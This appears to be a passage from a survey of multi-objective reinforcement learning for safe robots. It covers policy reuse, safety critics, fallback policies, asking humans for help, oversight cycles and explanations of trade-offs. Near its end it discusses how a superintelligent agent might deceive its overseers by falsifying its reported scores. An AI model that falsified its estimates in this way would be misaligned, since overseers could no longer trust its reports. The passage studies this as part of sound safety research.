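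Combining policies helps only while the coverage set is incomplete, because with a complete set the robot could look up the best policy. For the two-leg errand, the coverage set has three policies: fast on both legs if an incident counts for less than 0.71 deliveries, slow on both if it counts for more than five, and slow then fast in between. A robot that has stored only the first two can combine them to produce the third for every incident weight in that range.

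The same happened in the submarine treasure game, where combining the first three policies SFOLS trained reproduced the entire coverage set. In the four-room building, a method that always trains for the weights on which its policies perform worst did better than SFOLS for the first five policies, but then stopped improving while SFOLS kept improving. On a robot arm with four targets, the other methods had not matched the result SFOLS reached with five policies, even after training three times as many.

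Alegre and colleagues then changed the arm's weights at random every 10,000 steps. The combined policies from SFOLS always earned at least as much reward as the alternatives, with no further training. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent struggled because it had to adapt again after each change.

### Training where improvement is certain

Linear support chooses the next trade-off to train on by estimating optimistically how much a new policy might gain there. Suppose it has found the always-fast and always-slow policies for the errand. They tie when one incident counts as much as 1.25 deliveries, with both scoring 3.75. The only bounds so far are that no policy makes more than ten deliveries or causes less than one incident. A new policy might therefore score as much as 10 − 1.25 = 8.75, a gain of 5. The best policy for this trade-off actually scores 5.625.

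In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) replace this estimate with a gain the robot can certainly achieve. They combine the stored policies at each tie and measure how much the combination improves on the best single policy. Here the gain is 5.625 − 3.75 = 1.875. Their algorithm, GPI-LS, trains next at the tie where this gain is largest.

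Better policies may still exist when the gain is zero, so GPI-LS has to try every set of weights tied at zero before it stops. But it trains first on weights where improvement is certain, and it can keep a half-trained policy if that policy helps. With exact evaluation, the collection never gets worse. If the learner eventually comes within some margin of the best score for each set of weights it tries, the finished collection is within the same margin for all weights.

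A second version, GPI-PD, applies the idea to individual experiences. It learns a model of the environment, uses the model to generate extra practice, and concentrates on situations where the stored policies together promise a much better result than the current policy expects. The priority of an experience is the size of

**w** · **r** + γ × (best score any stored policy forecasts in s′) − (current policy's forecast for a in s)

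With only one stored policy, this is the usual error that Q-learning corrects.

Alegre and colleagues gave each algorithm 4,000 steps per round of training in the treasure game. GPI-LS quickly brought its worst-case utility loss close to zero. SFOLS didn't, because 4,000 steps were often too few to find the best policy, so it kept adding poor policies and incorrectly choosing where to train next. The envelope method of Yang and colleagues, which trains on random weights, gave erratic results. Both new algorithms also reached almost zero loss in Minecart.

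On a simulated hopping robot that traded speed against jumping height, they beat a method that trained six agents in parallel and interacted with the environment ten times as much. Trial and error in the real world would put bystanders at risk, so needing fewer steps is a safety benefit, although none of these tests counted accidents.

An option keyboard uses another policy to choose new weights in each state, then combines the stored policies under those weights. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) proves that such an agent can handle every weighted sum of the reward features with fewer stored policies than a coverage set. The agent can also solve some tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features, provided that the best behaviour in each state matches some policy in the coverage set.

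### A better score with more incidents

All these guarantees apply only to the weighted score, so the combined policy can still do worse on an individual objective. In the errand, the combined policy scores 6 and the always-slow policy scores 4, but the combined policy causes 1.5 incidents instead of one. A manager who had approved only the slow policy might object to that increase.

Two policies that each respect a limit can also combine into one that breaks it. Suppose the limit is 4.5 incidents, an incident counts as much as half a delivery, and the robot has stored these two policies:

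| Policy | Deliveries | Expected incidents | Score at price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then slow | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Slow, then fast | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| Combined: fast, then fast | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

On the first leg, the robot considers driving fast and then following the second policy, which also drives fast on the second leg. This option has a predicted score of 7.5, the highest available. Each stored policy took a risk on one leg and compensated for it on the other, but the combined policy takes both risks.

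A designer can't read the combined policy's safety from the stored forecasts either, because a different stored policy may take over as the robot moves on. The weighted score will be at least as good as in the winning forecast, but the number of incidents can be higher. The designer therefore has to evaluate the combined policy's own incident count before using that policy under a limit on incidents.

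### Moving safety estimates to a new task

When a robot's job changes but its surroundings don't, relearning safety seems wasteful. In their 2018 paper with the care-robot example, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues argue that a robot that has learned to deliver mail without collisions could reuse its collision values when it starts collecting rubbish.

Keeping collisions separate from mail does make this possible, but a collision value also depends on what the robot does next. It has two parts:

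expected collisions = collisions during this step + collisions afterwards, under the old policy

The first part carries over because driving fast past an open door is equally dangerous whether the vehicle is carrying letters or rubbish. The second part describes the rest of the mail round.

Suppose the mail robot enters the ward corridor and turns into the post room after five metres. It has learned to expect 0.1 collisions from entering the corridor. A rubbish robot would carry on past the beds to the bins at the far end of the ward and might cause 0.6 collisions, so the old value underestimates its risk by a factor of six. Old values can also overestimate risk, for example if the mail robot always left the loading bay through a crowded entrance and the new robot only empties a bin there and turns back.

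The robot could instead learn the fewest collisions possible after each action, a number that doesn't depend on whether the task involves mail or rubbish. A high value means the action is dangerous whatever the task, but a low value can be misleading if the robot doesn't go on to minimise collisions. The separately learned values in Minecart have the same problem. Without such a value, the robot has to update the old values under its new policy, starting from what it learned on the mail round.

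### Reusing a safety critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a network of this kind, called a safety critic, on one task and used it to protect the robot while it learned another. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future failure, such as falling over. Its value is 1 in a failure state, and elsewhere it is

failure estimate for (s, a) = γE[failure estimate for (s′, a′)]

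The first task takes place where failures do little harm, for example in simulation or at low speed. On the new task, the robot samples several actions, discards those whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold, and chooses from the rest. If none remain, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimate.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had to decide which policy's future behaviour the critic should describe. A critic trained on everything the robot did during its first task, including early random movements, would rate even a careful step as dangerous, because reckless steps often followed it. The team therefore trained the critic on policies that it was already filtering. Its estimates then describe a robot whose actions are still filtered, as they are on the new task.

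They tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- **Navigation:** an agent crossed a narrow bridge between lava pits or took a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of attempts while learning.
- **Walking:** a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and without the critic about three times as often.
- **Handling:** a robot hand learned to turn a cube further than before. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it also did the task less well than an unrestricted learner because the critic was too cautious.

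Users could partly control the risk by setting the threshold. At a permitted failure probability of 0.05, the navigating agent took the detour, and at 0.2 it went straight between the pits.

The proof that the robot stays below the threshold assumes that the critic is exact and that the first task covered every state and action the robot meets in the second. A new task is quite likely to break the coverage assumption, since it sends the robot to new places. The experiments were a weak test of this assumption, because walking slightly faster and turning a cube further are harder versions of the same task, whereas switching from mail to rubbish changes the robot's route.

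### Taking risk into account

A forecast of the average also hides how much outcomes vary. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, store the variances and covariances of the feature totals alongside their averages, and score each forecast by

**w** · **ψ** + (β/2) × variance of the weighted total

A negative β makes the agent avoid uncertain outcomes. With β = −0.5, an action with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 4, so the agent prefers an action with an average of 4.5 and a variance of 0.5, which scores 4.375. This formula approximates a risk-averse utility function for which Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that generalised policy improvement still works.

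They also found that storing cautious policies is not enough, because the rule that chooses between them must be cautious too. In a small grid with two kinds of trap, they trained the best risk-averse policy for each of two tasks, one that penalized both kinds and one that penalized neither. A new task penalized only one kind. When the agent chose between the old policies by their average scores alone, it missed the best risk-averse route. It found that route when it also considered the variance of the scores.

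In the four-room building, now with traps that occasionally went off and ended the run, ordinary successor features earned more reward than the risk-aware version. But the ordinary agent's failures increased slightly over 128 tasks, while the risk-aware agent's gradually fell. On the robot arm, the risk-aware agent failed much less often at targets it had never trained for, although most of the dangerous areas surrounded those targets.

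Variance is an imperfect measure of danger. A robot that always causes exactly one incident per shift has zero variance in its incident count. Unexpected gains also increase variance, so they count as risk. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added harmless objects to the four-room building, each giving a bonus 5% of the time, and the risk-aware agent left them alone.

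### Carrying a limit to a new task

Feng and colleagues instead limit the expected safety cost. They point out that generalised policy improvement doesn't by itself keep the robot within such a limit, and that the right penalty for an incident differs from task to task. Their method, SFT-CoP, forecasts reward and safety separately. It adjusts the penalty in the usual way, raising it when the best policy breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise, but considers only stored policies. Once the penalty settles, the robot uses it to combine those policies. This requires no training on the new task, and the robot can repeat the calculation as it acts.

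In the errand, suppose the limit is two incidents and the robot has stored two policies, always driving fast and always driving slowly. The penalty per incident settles at 1.25, where the two policies score equally, and the combined policy drives slowly and then fast. It makes 7.5 deliveries with 1.5 incidents, while a random mixture of the stored policies would average only 6.25 deliveries within the limit.

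If the limit is 1.2 incidents, however, the estimated price is still 1.25, because the same two policies tie at that price. The robot therefore behaves the same way, causes 1.5 incidents and breaks the limit, even though all its forecasts are exact. The correct price is 5, but the robot could work that out only if it had also stored the slow-then-fast policy. The bound on the loss in Feng and colleagues' theorem accounts for this error by growing with the gap between the estimated and correct prices. But the bound applies to the total of reward and priced safety, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within the limit.

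SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures of the five methods compared in the four-room building, on the robot arm, and in a room where a robot had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Two safe-learning methods that started each task from scratch never converged, and did especially badly on later tasks. In the four-room building, estimating the weight on safety led to fewer failures than ignoring safety or fixing the weight at 1, and updating the estimate more often reduced failures further. Failures still occurred during learning because the agents kept exploring. The method also works only with a finite set of actions.

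Most later work combines policies in the same way. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this as its main transfer method and mentions constraints only as an extension.

### Reusing skills under a priority order

Designers who put safety strictly first can reuse old skills without setting a numerical trade-off between safety and performance. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces PSQD, which learns a separate solution for each subtask and combines them in order of priority. The robot could learn separately to avoid people and to collect rubbish, then combine the two skills immediately, with avoidance ranked first. PSQD then adapts the old solutions to the combined task.

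The adaptation matters here because the performance forecast is for behaviour the robot can no longer follow. If the robot learned to collect rubbish without restrictions, its forecasts assume it can cut through the ward. Once the safety skill rules that out, the bins at the far end take longer to reach, and the robot may do better to empty the ones in the lobby. It can learn this only by updating its rubbish forecasts under the restriction, while the safety skill continues to limit which actions it may try.

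## Monitoring the trade-off while the agent runs

Forecasts that were accurate in training can become inaccurate once the robot is at work, and somebody has to notice when they do. Separate estimates for deliveries and incidents let a manager compare each forecast with what happens. They also let the robot use the safety estimate to switch to a safer policy, and ask a person when it meets an unfamiliar trade-off.

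### A fall in safety that the total hides

Suppose an avoided incident is worth two deliveries and the robot follows policy C, with a value vector of (5, −1). The robot keeps learning, and a month later its value vector is (9, −3). The weighted total is 3 both times, so a manager who watches only that total sees no change, although the expected number of incidents has tripled. If the screen shows deliveries and incidents separately, the manager can set an alarm at two incidents per shift, however many deliveries the robot makes.

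Such offsetting changes are likely, because an agent that maximises the total will accept any extra incident that brings in more than two deliveries.

### Comparing forecasts with incident counts

The simplest check is to record which policy ran, add up its forecasts and compare the total with the number of incidents. Policy C is forecast to cause 40 incidents over 40 shifts. Suppose the log shows 58. If incidents are independent and occur at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is √40, or about 6.3, so the excess of 18 is about 2.8 standard deviations. If the forecast were correct, a count of 58 or more would occur about once in 230 checks.

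Even this might not show in the weighted total. If the robot also made 236 deliveries instead of the expected 200, its score would be 236 − 2 × 58 = 120, as predicted.

The check has several weaknesses:

- **Clusters:** if incidents always come in pairs, the standard deviation rises to 8.9 and the excess is only two standard deviations.
- **Repeated checks:** a company that runs the check on 100 robots has a 36% chance of at least one false alarm each time.
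- **Discounting:** with γ = 0.9, an incident ten steps away adds only 0.35 to the forecast, so the manager needs an undiscounted forecast to compare with a plain count.
- **Rare harm:** if the robot should injure someone once in 1,000 shifts but the true rate is ten times higher, 40 shifts will still pass without an injury two times out of three.

An excess also doesn't show whether the original forecast was too low, for the reasons given earlier, or the corridors have become busier. The arithmetic is standard, but this example is an illustration, not an experiment.

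### Switching to a fallback policy

Counting works only after people or property have come to harm. A safety forecast can trigger a response earlier, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, showed. They used the kind of safety critic that Srinivasan and colleagues developed to predict failures. But instead of picking a safer action from the ordinary policy's proposals, Recovery RL hands control to a second policy, trained only to reduce the risk:

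1. Designers record controlled failures, for example by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. The critic and the recovery policy train on these recordings.
2. During operation, the task policy, which maximises only the task reward, proposes an action.
3. If the critic's estimate for that action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The task policy learns from the result as if its own proposal had caused it. Without this step, it rarely completed the task.
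5. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn from the behaviour of the two policies combined.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other methods on six simulated tasks. They also tested it on a surgical research robot that had to move its tip past obstacles using camera images. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its failures, after adding one to each. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the real robot.

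This ratio has the same flaw as a weighted total, because very different results can get the same score. Ten successes with no failures score 11, and so do 109 successes with nine failures. But Recovery RL also does well when successes and failures are counted separately. In five of the six simulated tasks, it succeeded about as often as the next best method or more often, and it was among the safest methods in all six.

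They also recorded how many of the remaining failures happened while the recovery policy was in control. They tried one recovery policy that learned directly from experience and another that planned with a learned model of the environment.

| Task | Direct learning | Planning with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block from a group | 95% | 98% |
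| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it, perhaps sometimes because the warning came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor in such cases. Calling one wouldn't have helped the surgical robot, whose failures all happened without an alarm. Its discount factor of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05 allowed little warning, since even a certain collision triggers the recovery policy only when it is at most five steps away.

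An alarm is also useless without a safe response. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms and successful recoveries, because a robot that keeps stopping unnecessarily hasn't solved the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

A delivery robot that parks as its fallback can block an emergency trolley in a corridor. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that a system with only one fallback may break a safety limit that another available policy would have met. A coverage set could supply several candidate fallbacks, such as driving slowly out of the way. The paper distinguishes these candidates from a true backup policy, which is guaranteed to return the system to a safe condition. Simulating a stored policy a few seconds ahead doesn't show that it will stay safe afterwards.

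### When the safety estimate is unreliable

A critic can predict a low risk because its training data contain nothing like the current situation. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore trains a critic that also estimates how well its data support each prediction. The recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is too high or the support is too weak.

Each method was used to train a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector, in three sessions of three hours each. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate after training.

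| Method | Unsafe events | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary critic, triggered by risk | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI's critic, triggered by risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI's critic, triggered by risk or weak support | 15 | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from the second trigger, since without it the new critic did little better than the old one. SEVI detected fewer unsafe runs in unfamiliar conditions, where a monitor matters most. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the share it detected fell from 82% to 57%, though it was still more accurate overall than the alternatives.

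Other recent work studies what happens after control switches away from the task policy. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the robot learns during operation when to return control to the task policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026) keeps its recovery policy available permanently. On a simulated four-legged robot, the recovery policy reduced falls but did not eliminate them, and it was still intervening slightly after 16 million steps.

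Fallback policies are the best-tested way to use a separate safety estimate at run time, although most of the evidence comes from robots that were still learning. The method needs only a safety estimate that the designer hasn't added to the reward, not a whole coverage set.

### Handing the decision to a person

SEVI's second trigger responds to uncertainty about what will happen. But a robot can predict the outcomes well and still not know which one people would prefer. In their reply to *Reward is Enough*, Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent recognise such cases and pass the decision to a responsible person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one.

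One example is a parrot loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal, but it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there may be no time to ask a person or to shut down safely. The system must then act at once and report what it did so people can review the decision.

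One way to do this is to keep track of which weights fit people's past decisions. Suppose a manager's choices show only that an avoided incident is worth between 1.5 and 5 deliveries. At the busy junction, waiting is better than driving slowly only if an avoided incident is worth more than 4 deliveries. The manager's range includes values on both sides of 4, so the robot has a reason to ask. But even at 5, driving slowly scores only half a delivery less than waiting, and a busy manager might want questions only when the possible loss is larger.

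*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests a related problem, in which an agent asks for help because it may lack the skill for a task. The agents trained alone and then faced unfamiliar tasks. At every step, an agent could hand control to a simulated expert, which incurred a penalty, or take it back. Across 19 environments and 23 methods, no method was best in more than three environments. In several environments, handing over at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods. Agents that practised with the expert on the test tasks did much better in ten environments, so the methods had plenty of room for improvement. The experiments did not test whether an agent can recognise an unfamiliar trade-off between objectives, so they leave the proposal of Vamplew and colleagues untested.

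In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that when some mistakes are irreparable, a learning algorithm must in general either ask a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor follows a kind of policy that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for such cases. Its average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. It requires an agent that can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and a mentor who answers before the agent acts, which may not be possible in the parrot example.

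The guarantee also tightens very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)) after T steps. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. This is a worst-case bound, so a real agent might learn much faster.

### Reviewing and adjusting

Vamplew and colleagues place these decisions in a larger cycle. The agent learns a set of policies, an overseer selects one, and the agent runs it. After an incident or at a regular inspection, the overseer reviews the results and the agent's explanation of its choice, and can then change the weights, the objectives or the set of policies.

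If deliveries were as expected over the 40 shifts with 58 incidents, the manager can correct policy C's forecast to (5, −1.45). When one incident counts as much as two deliveries, C now scores 2.1 and B scores 2, so C stays in use, provided B's forecast is still correct. If the corridors have become busier, B's forecast is probably wrong too, and the robot has to estimate the whole set again.

After the review, the manager might instead decide that avoiding one incident is worth giving up four deliveries. C then scores −0.8, so the robot should stay parked until someone finds a better policy. If most of the incidents involved children on a new ward, the designers may need to add children's safety as an objective and retrain the robot.

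Vamplew and colleagues call this kind of cycle essential for future AI but report no experiment with it. They also allow the overseer to be the agent itself or another AI system. An agent that reviews its own work may repeat the mistake that caused the incident.

### Several versions of the same objective

The review depends on the reward functions measuring what people care about. In their 2018 paper, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues suggested having several people write reward functions independently, so that disagreement between the functions would expose a faulty one.

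For the delivery robot, one team could count signals from the bumper, another could count incident reports from staff, and a third could use the corridor cameras. If a loose cable disables the bumper sensor, the first count drops to zero while the other two stay the same. The designer has to keep the three scores separate, because adding them would hide this disagreement and make it look like a modest improvement.

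If each team independently had a 10% chance of overlooking a particular harm, all three would overlook it only once in 1,000 cases. But teams with the same training and the same idea of what counts as an incident are likely to overlook the same harms. *Physical AI* (2026) warns more generally that one shared failure can disable several safeguards at once. The 2018 suggestion is also an untested proposal.

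### What the estimates can miss

A value vector, like the Pareto front, shows only what the objectives measure, so a robot that regularly blocks a fire door may still have excellent delivery and incident counts. Even the parrot example works only if the factory's designers included animal safety among the objectives.

Policy C's forecast also stops applying if a recovery policy takes over for a tenth of the shift, so the 40-shift check is valid only for shifts that C controlled throughout. An agent that infers its own weights needs to record the weights it used as well as its predictions, because the overseer has to know both.

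The most serious weakness is that the estimates come from the system the overseer is trying to check. If the robot's camera misses people in dark clothing, the robot underestimates the danger both when it chooses a route and when it reports its forecast. The incident count should therefore come from another source, such as staff reports or separate cameras.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might want to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, or might behave in ways too complex for people to understand. They argue that oversight is still worth attempting and that separate objectives make an agent more transparent, but they don't claim that this would keep a superintelligent agent under control. An agent that can falsify one score can also falsify two, so separate estimates protect much better against mistakes than against deception.

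## Explaining trade-offs to people

A manager reviewing a shift may ask why the robot drove slowly at one moment in the log. The designer can explain this by comparing the forecasts for different actions in that state. The manager may also ask why the robot was running policy C at all, when policy B makes three more deliveries. To answer that, the designer compares C's totals for a whole shift with those of other policies the robot could have followed.

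### Why the robot took this action

At the busy junction, the robot forecast (6, −3) for driving fast and (5, −1) for driving slowly. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives (−1, 2), so driving slowly loses one delivery and avoids two incidents. If an incident counts as much as two deliveries, the robot loses one delivery for a benefit equal to four. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) introduced this subtraction in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* and drew the result as a bar chart with one bar per objective.

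The chart gets hard to read when there are many objectives. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Suppose the robot has six objectives, and the designer has multiplied each difference by its weight, so that all of them are in deliveries:

| Objective | Driving slowly minus driving fast |
|---|---|
| Incidents | +4.0 |
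| Battery | +1.2 |
| Noise | +0.5 |
| Late arrivals | −3.5 |
| Deliveries | −1.0 |
| Blocked corridors | −0.2 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add up the disadvantages, which come to 4.7.
2. Add up the advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 4.7. Incidents give 4, and battery brings the total to 5.2, so these two are the critical advantages.
3. Leave out the smallest critical advantage, here battery, which brings the total back to 4.
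4. Add up the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 4. Late arrivals give 3.5, and lost deliveries bring the total to 4.5.

The manager learns that fewer incidents and battery savings together outweigh all the disadvantages of driving slowly. Fewer incidents alone would not have been enough to outweigh late arrivals and lost deliveries. The explanation leaves out noise and blocked corridors.

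The explanation can omit safety in the same way. Suppose an action gains five deliveries but loses the equivalent of two deliveries in battery and 1.5 in incidents. The one advantage outweighs both disadvantages together, so step 3 leaves a total of zero and step 4 stops after the largest disadvantage, which is battery. The explanation then compares deliveries with battery and leaves out the extra incidents. A designer who uses this method for safety should display the incident bar whatever its size.

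Like the vector update, the subtraction requires all the forecasts to describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that this update converges to the correct value for each objective under the optimal policy, provided the forecasts are stored in a table and there are no ties.

In the experiments, learning each objective independently caused the problem described earlier. In a small grid world, an agent standing just below a treasure chest kept driving into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate forecasts showed that this happened because the agent expected some gold as well as the treasure from every action except the step up to the chest. One forecast assumed the agent would go to the gold, and the other assumed it would go to the chest.

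Engineers may get more from such charts than managers do. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on extra rewards that designers had added to speed up learning, and hardly at all on the reward for landing safely. They also found that another agent predicted positive values for some penalties, which is impossible, and traced the error to the training algorithm. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to agents that use a separate network to choose actions.

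### Why the robot follows this policy

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a robot's plan by comparing it with plans the robot could have chosen instead. The robot crosses a building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. They use a template to state what an alternative would improve and by how much, what it would make worse, and that the improvement isn't worth the loss.

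If avoiding an incident is worth two deliveries, the explanation for choosing policy C would be that B makes three more deliveries per shift but causes two more incidents, and three deliveries aren't worth two incidents. The template doesn't include break-even values, but the designer can add them. B would be the best choice if avoiding an incident were worth less than 1.5 deliveries, and D, the parked robot, would be best if it were worth more than 5. The manager then only has to decide whether the value is between 1.5 and 5 deliveries, which is easier than naming an exact number.

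The manager's conclusion depends on which alternatives the method shows. For each objective, Sukkerd and colleagues look for policies that improve it by at least a set minimum, and pick the one that does best on the other objectives. They consider only policies without random choices, which are easier to describe. If the designer sets the minimum at one more delivery than C makes, the method selects E, which has two more deliveries and 1.6 more incidents. The break-even point is then 1.25 deliveries per incident. A manager who considers avoiding an incident worth 1.4 deliveries would correctly conclude that C beats E, but would not learn that B beats both. If the minimum is three more deliveries, the method selects B. Sukkerd and colleagues leave open how to set this minimum, and suggest that it could come from the user's own question.

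Units also matter, because an intrusiveness score of 9 means little to most people. The robot instead reports how many places it will pass through without intruding and how many where it will be somewhat or very intrusive.

### Making a large set readable

Comparing policies one pair at a time works for six policies, but the simulated truck described earlier had 22 on its front in medium traffic, and some tasks produce well over 100. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, sort such a set into groups, so that a manager can look at a few representative policies first. They group policies by both outcomes and behaviour, since similar totals can hide different behaviour, as in the submarine game:

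1. Run each policy 50 times and find the five states where the choice of action matters most, meaning those with the largest gap between the best and worst forecasts.
2. Measure how far apart every two policies are in their value vectors, and separately how far apart they are in their five states.
3. Start from random groupings and repeatedly split, merge and recombine them, keeping those whose groups are compact and well separated on one or both measures.

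The output is a range of groupings, some based mainly on outcomes, some mainly on behaviour and some on a compromise. Osika and colleagues compared this with a standard clustering method that used one measure at a time. They scored each method by the hypervolume of its groupings, with quality on the two measures as the objectives:

| Task | Both measures together | One measure at a time |
|---|---|---|
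| Highway driving | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Robot arm | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Moon landing | 2.45 | 1.75 |

Only the moon landing shows a large gain, but the case study on highway driving is more informative. All 12 of its policies avoided collisions, but they traded speed against keeping to the right-hand lane differently. In most cases, the groups based on outcomes matched those based on behaviour no better than chance. Videos of the key states showed habits that the totals did not reveal, such as slowing down while changing lanes or driving close to the car in front.

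The compromise grouping still missed one of these differences. It put three fast policies together, although two overtook readily and the third always stayed far behind the car in front, behaviour that Osika and colleagues consider potentially dangerous on a real road. They suggest showing non-technical users only one representative of each group, so a manager who saw one of the two overtaking policies would not learn about the third.

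Mone and colleagues avoid this problem by picking out unusual pairs instead of forming groups. They train a network to summarise recorded sequences of states and actions, then flag neighbouring policies on the front that behave very differently. In a simulated hopping task with 160 policies, outcomes and behaviour agreed closely overall, with scores of about 0.95 out of 1. But in one flagged pair with similar totals, one policy lunged forward with large, abrupt actions, while its neighbour stayed upright and moved smoothly. That difference could matter a lot for a robot working near people, though a person still has to decide whether it does.

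A user may also want to know which of an agent's habits produce a trade-off. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) cuts an agent's recorded runs into segments of 20 steps, groups similar segments and, for each group, trains a new agent on all the other segments. On a two-legged running robot with equal weights on speed and energy saving, leaving out a group of small, slow hops raised the speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy score from 2,129 to 1,813. The hops were therefore part of how the robot saved energy. Leaving out a group of long strides had the opposite effect. Training a new agent for every group takes a lot of computation.

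Another option is to ask for the user's preferences during training instead of ever showing them the whole set. In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), the user picks a favourite, and the method then searches only for policies that improve on it. This reached a preferred policy faster when the user cared mostly about one objective, but the search sometimes got stuck. The tests simulated users with formulas, so they don't show whether people would choose consistently.

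### What user studies found

People may like an explanation without understanding the agent any better, and even those who understand it may be unable to predict its next action. For safety, the most useful test is whether an explanation helps people notice that another policy would suit them better.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested this with 99 online participants. Each received a set of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices in three different buildings. All the participants saw the plan and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw up to three alternatives with the explanation. The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct,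 but odds are not probabilities. For a typical participant and question, their fitted model gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Robot's plan | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without the explanation, people missed a better plan more often than they spotted it, and they were about as confident as when the robot's plan was right. A value vector for one policy is therefore a weak basis for approving it, even for someone who knows the prices. The explanation helped because it showed people alternatives, which a robot with a coverage set already has. Real managers rarely have exact prices, so the benefit for them might be larger or smaller.

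*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could describe and predict an agent's behavior. In the study, 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game and guessed its next target at 14 points. After each guess, they saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more, one saw bars for six types of expected reward, one saw maps of the parts of the game that most influenced the agent's reward forecasts, and one saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions.

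People who had seen the bars gave better descriptions than those who had not, but only the group with both displays did significantly better than the group with neither. No group's predictions improved over the 14 rounds, and in three rounds the people with both displays predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some people tried to consider everything they had seen, while the others used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", which happened to work. In another round, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong because the agent's choice depended on its own health, which the maps showed but the bars did not. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, so that people who don't need them aren't overloaded.

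In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify the priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pac-Man. Participants saw either the most important moments of an agent's behaviour or the most common ones, with or without reward bars. The bars helped more than the choice of moments did, though seeing important moments also helped when two priorities were nearly equal.

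The Pac-Man agents also show why a list of rewards is a poor explanation of behavior. An ordinary pill earned the smallest reward, but the maze contained so many that an agent trained on the standard rewards mainly pursued them. Similarly, a robot with a large penalty for incidents may still spend most of its time pursuing deliveries if incidents are rare and deliveries are frequent.

More recent studies are mostly small. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study with 20 participants, summaries of a team's behaviour helped people answer questions about how its agents coordinated their tasks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked people to choose between reward functions for training an agent. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% chose no better than at random. Every participant found the choice easier with a score for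 how well each function matched a person's ranking of behaviour, and 73% liked the version with added visuals best. The help improved most people's choices, but three participants chose perfectly without it and took less time, so the ratings alone would have overstated how many people benefited.

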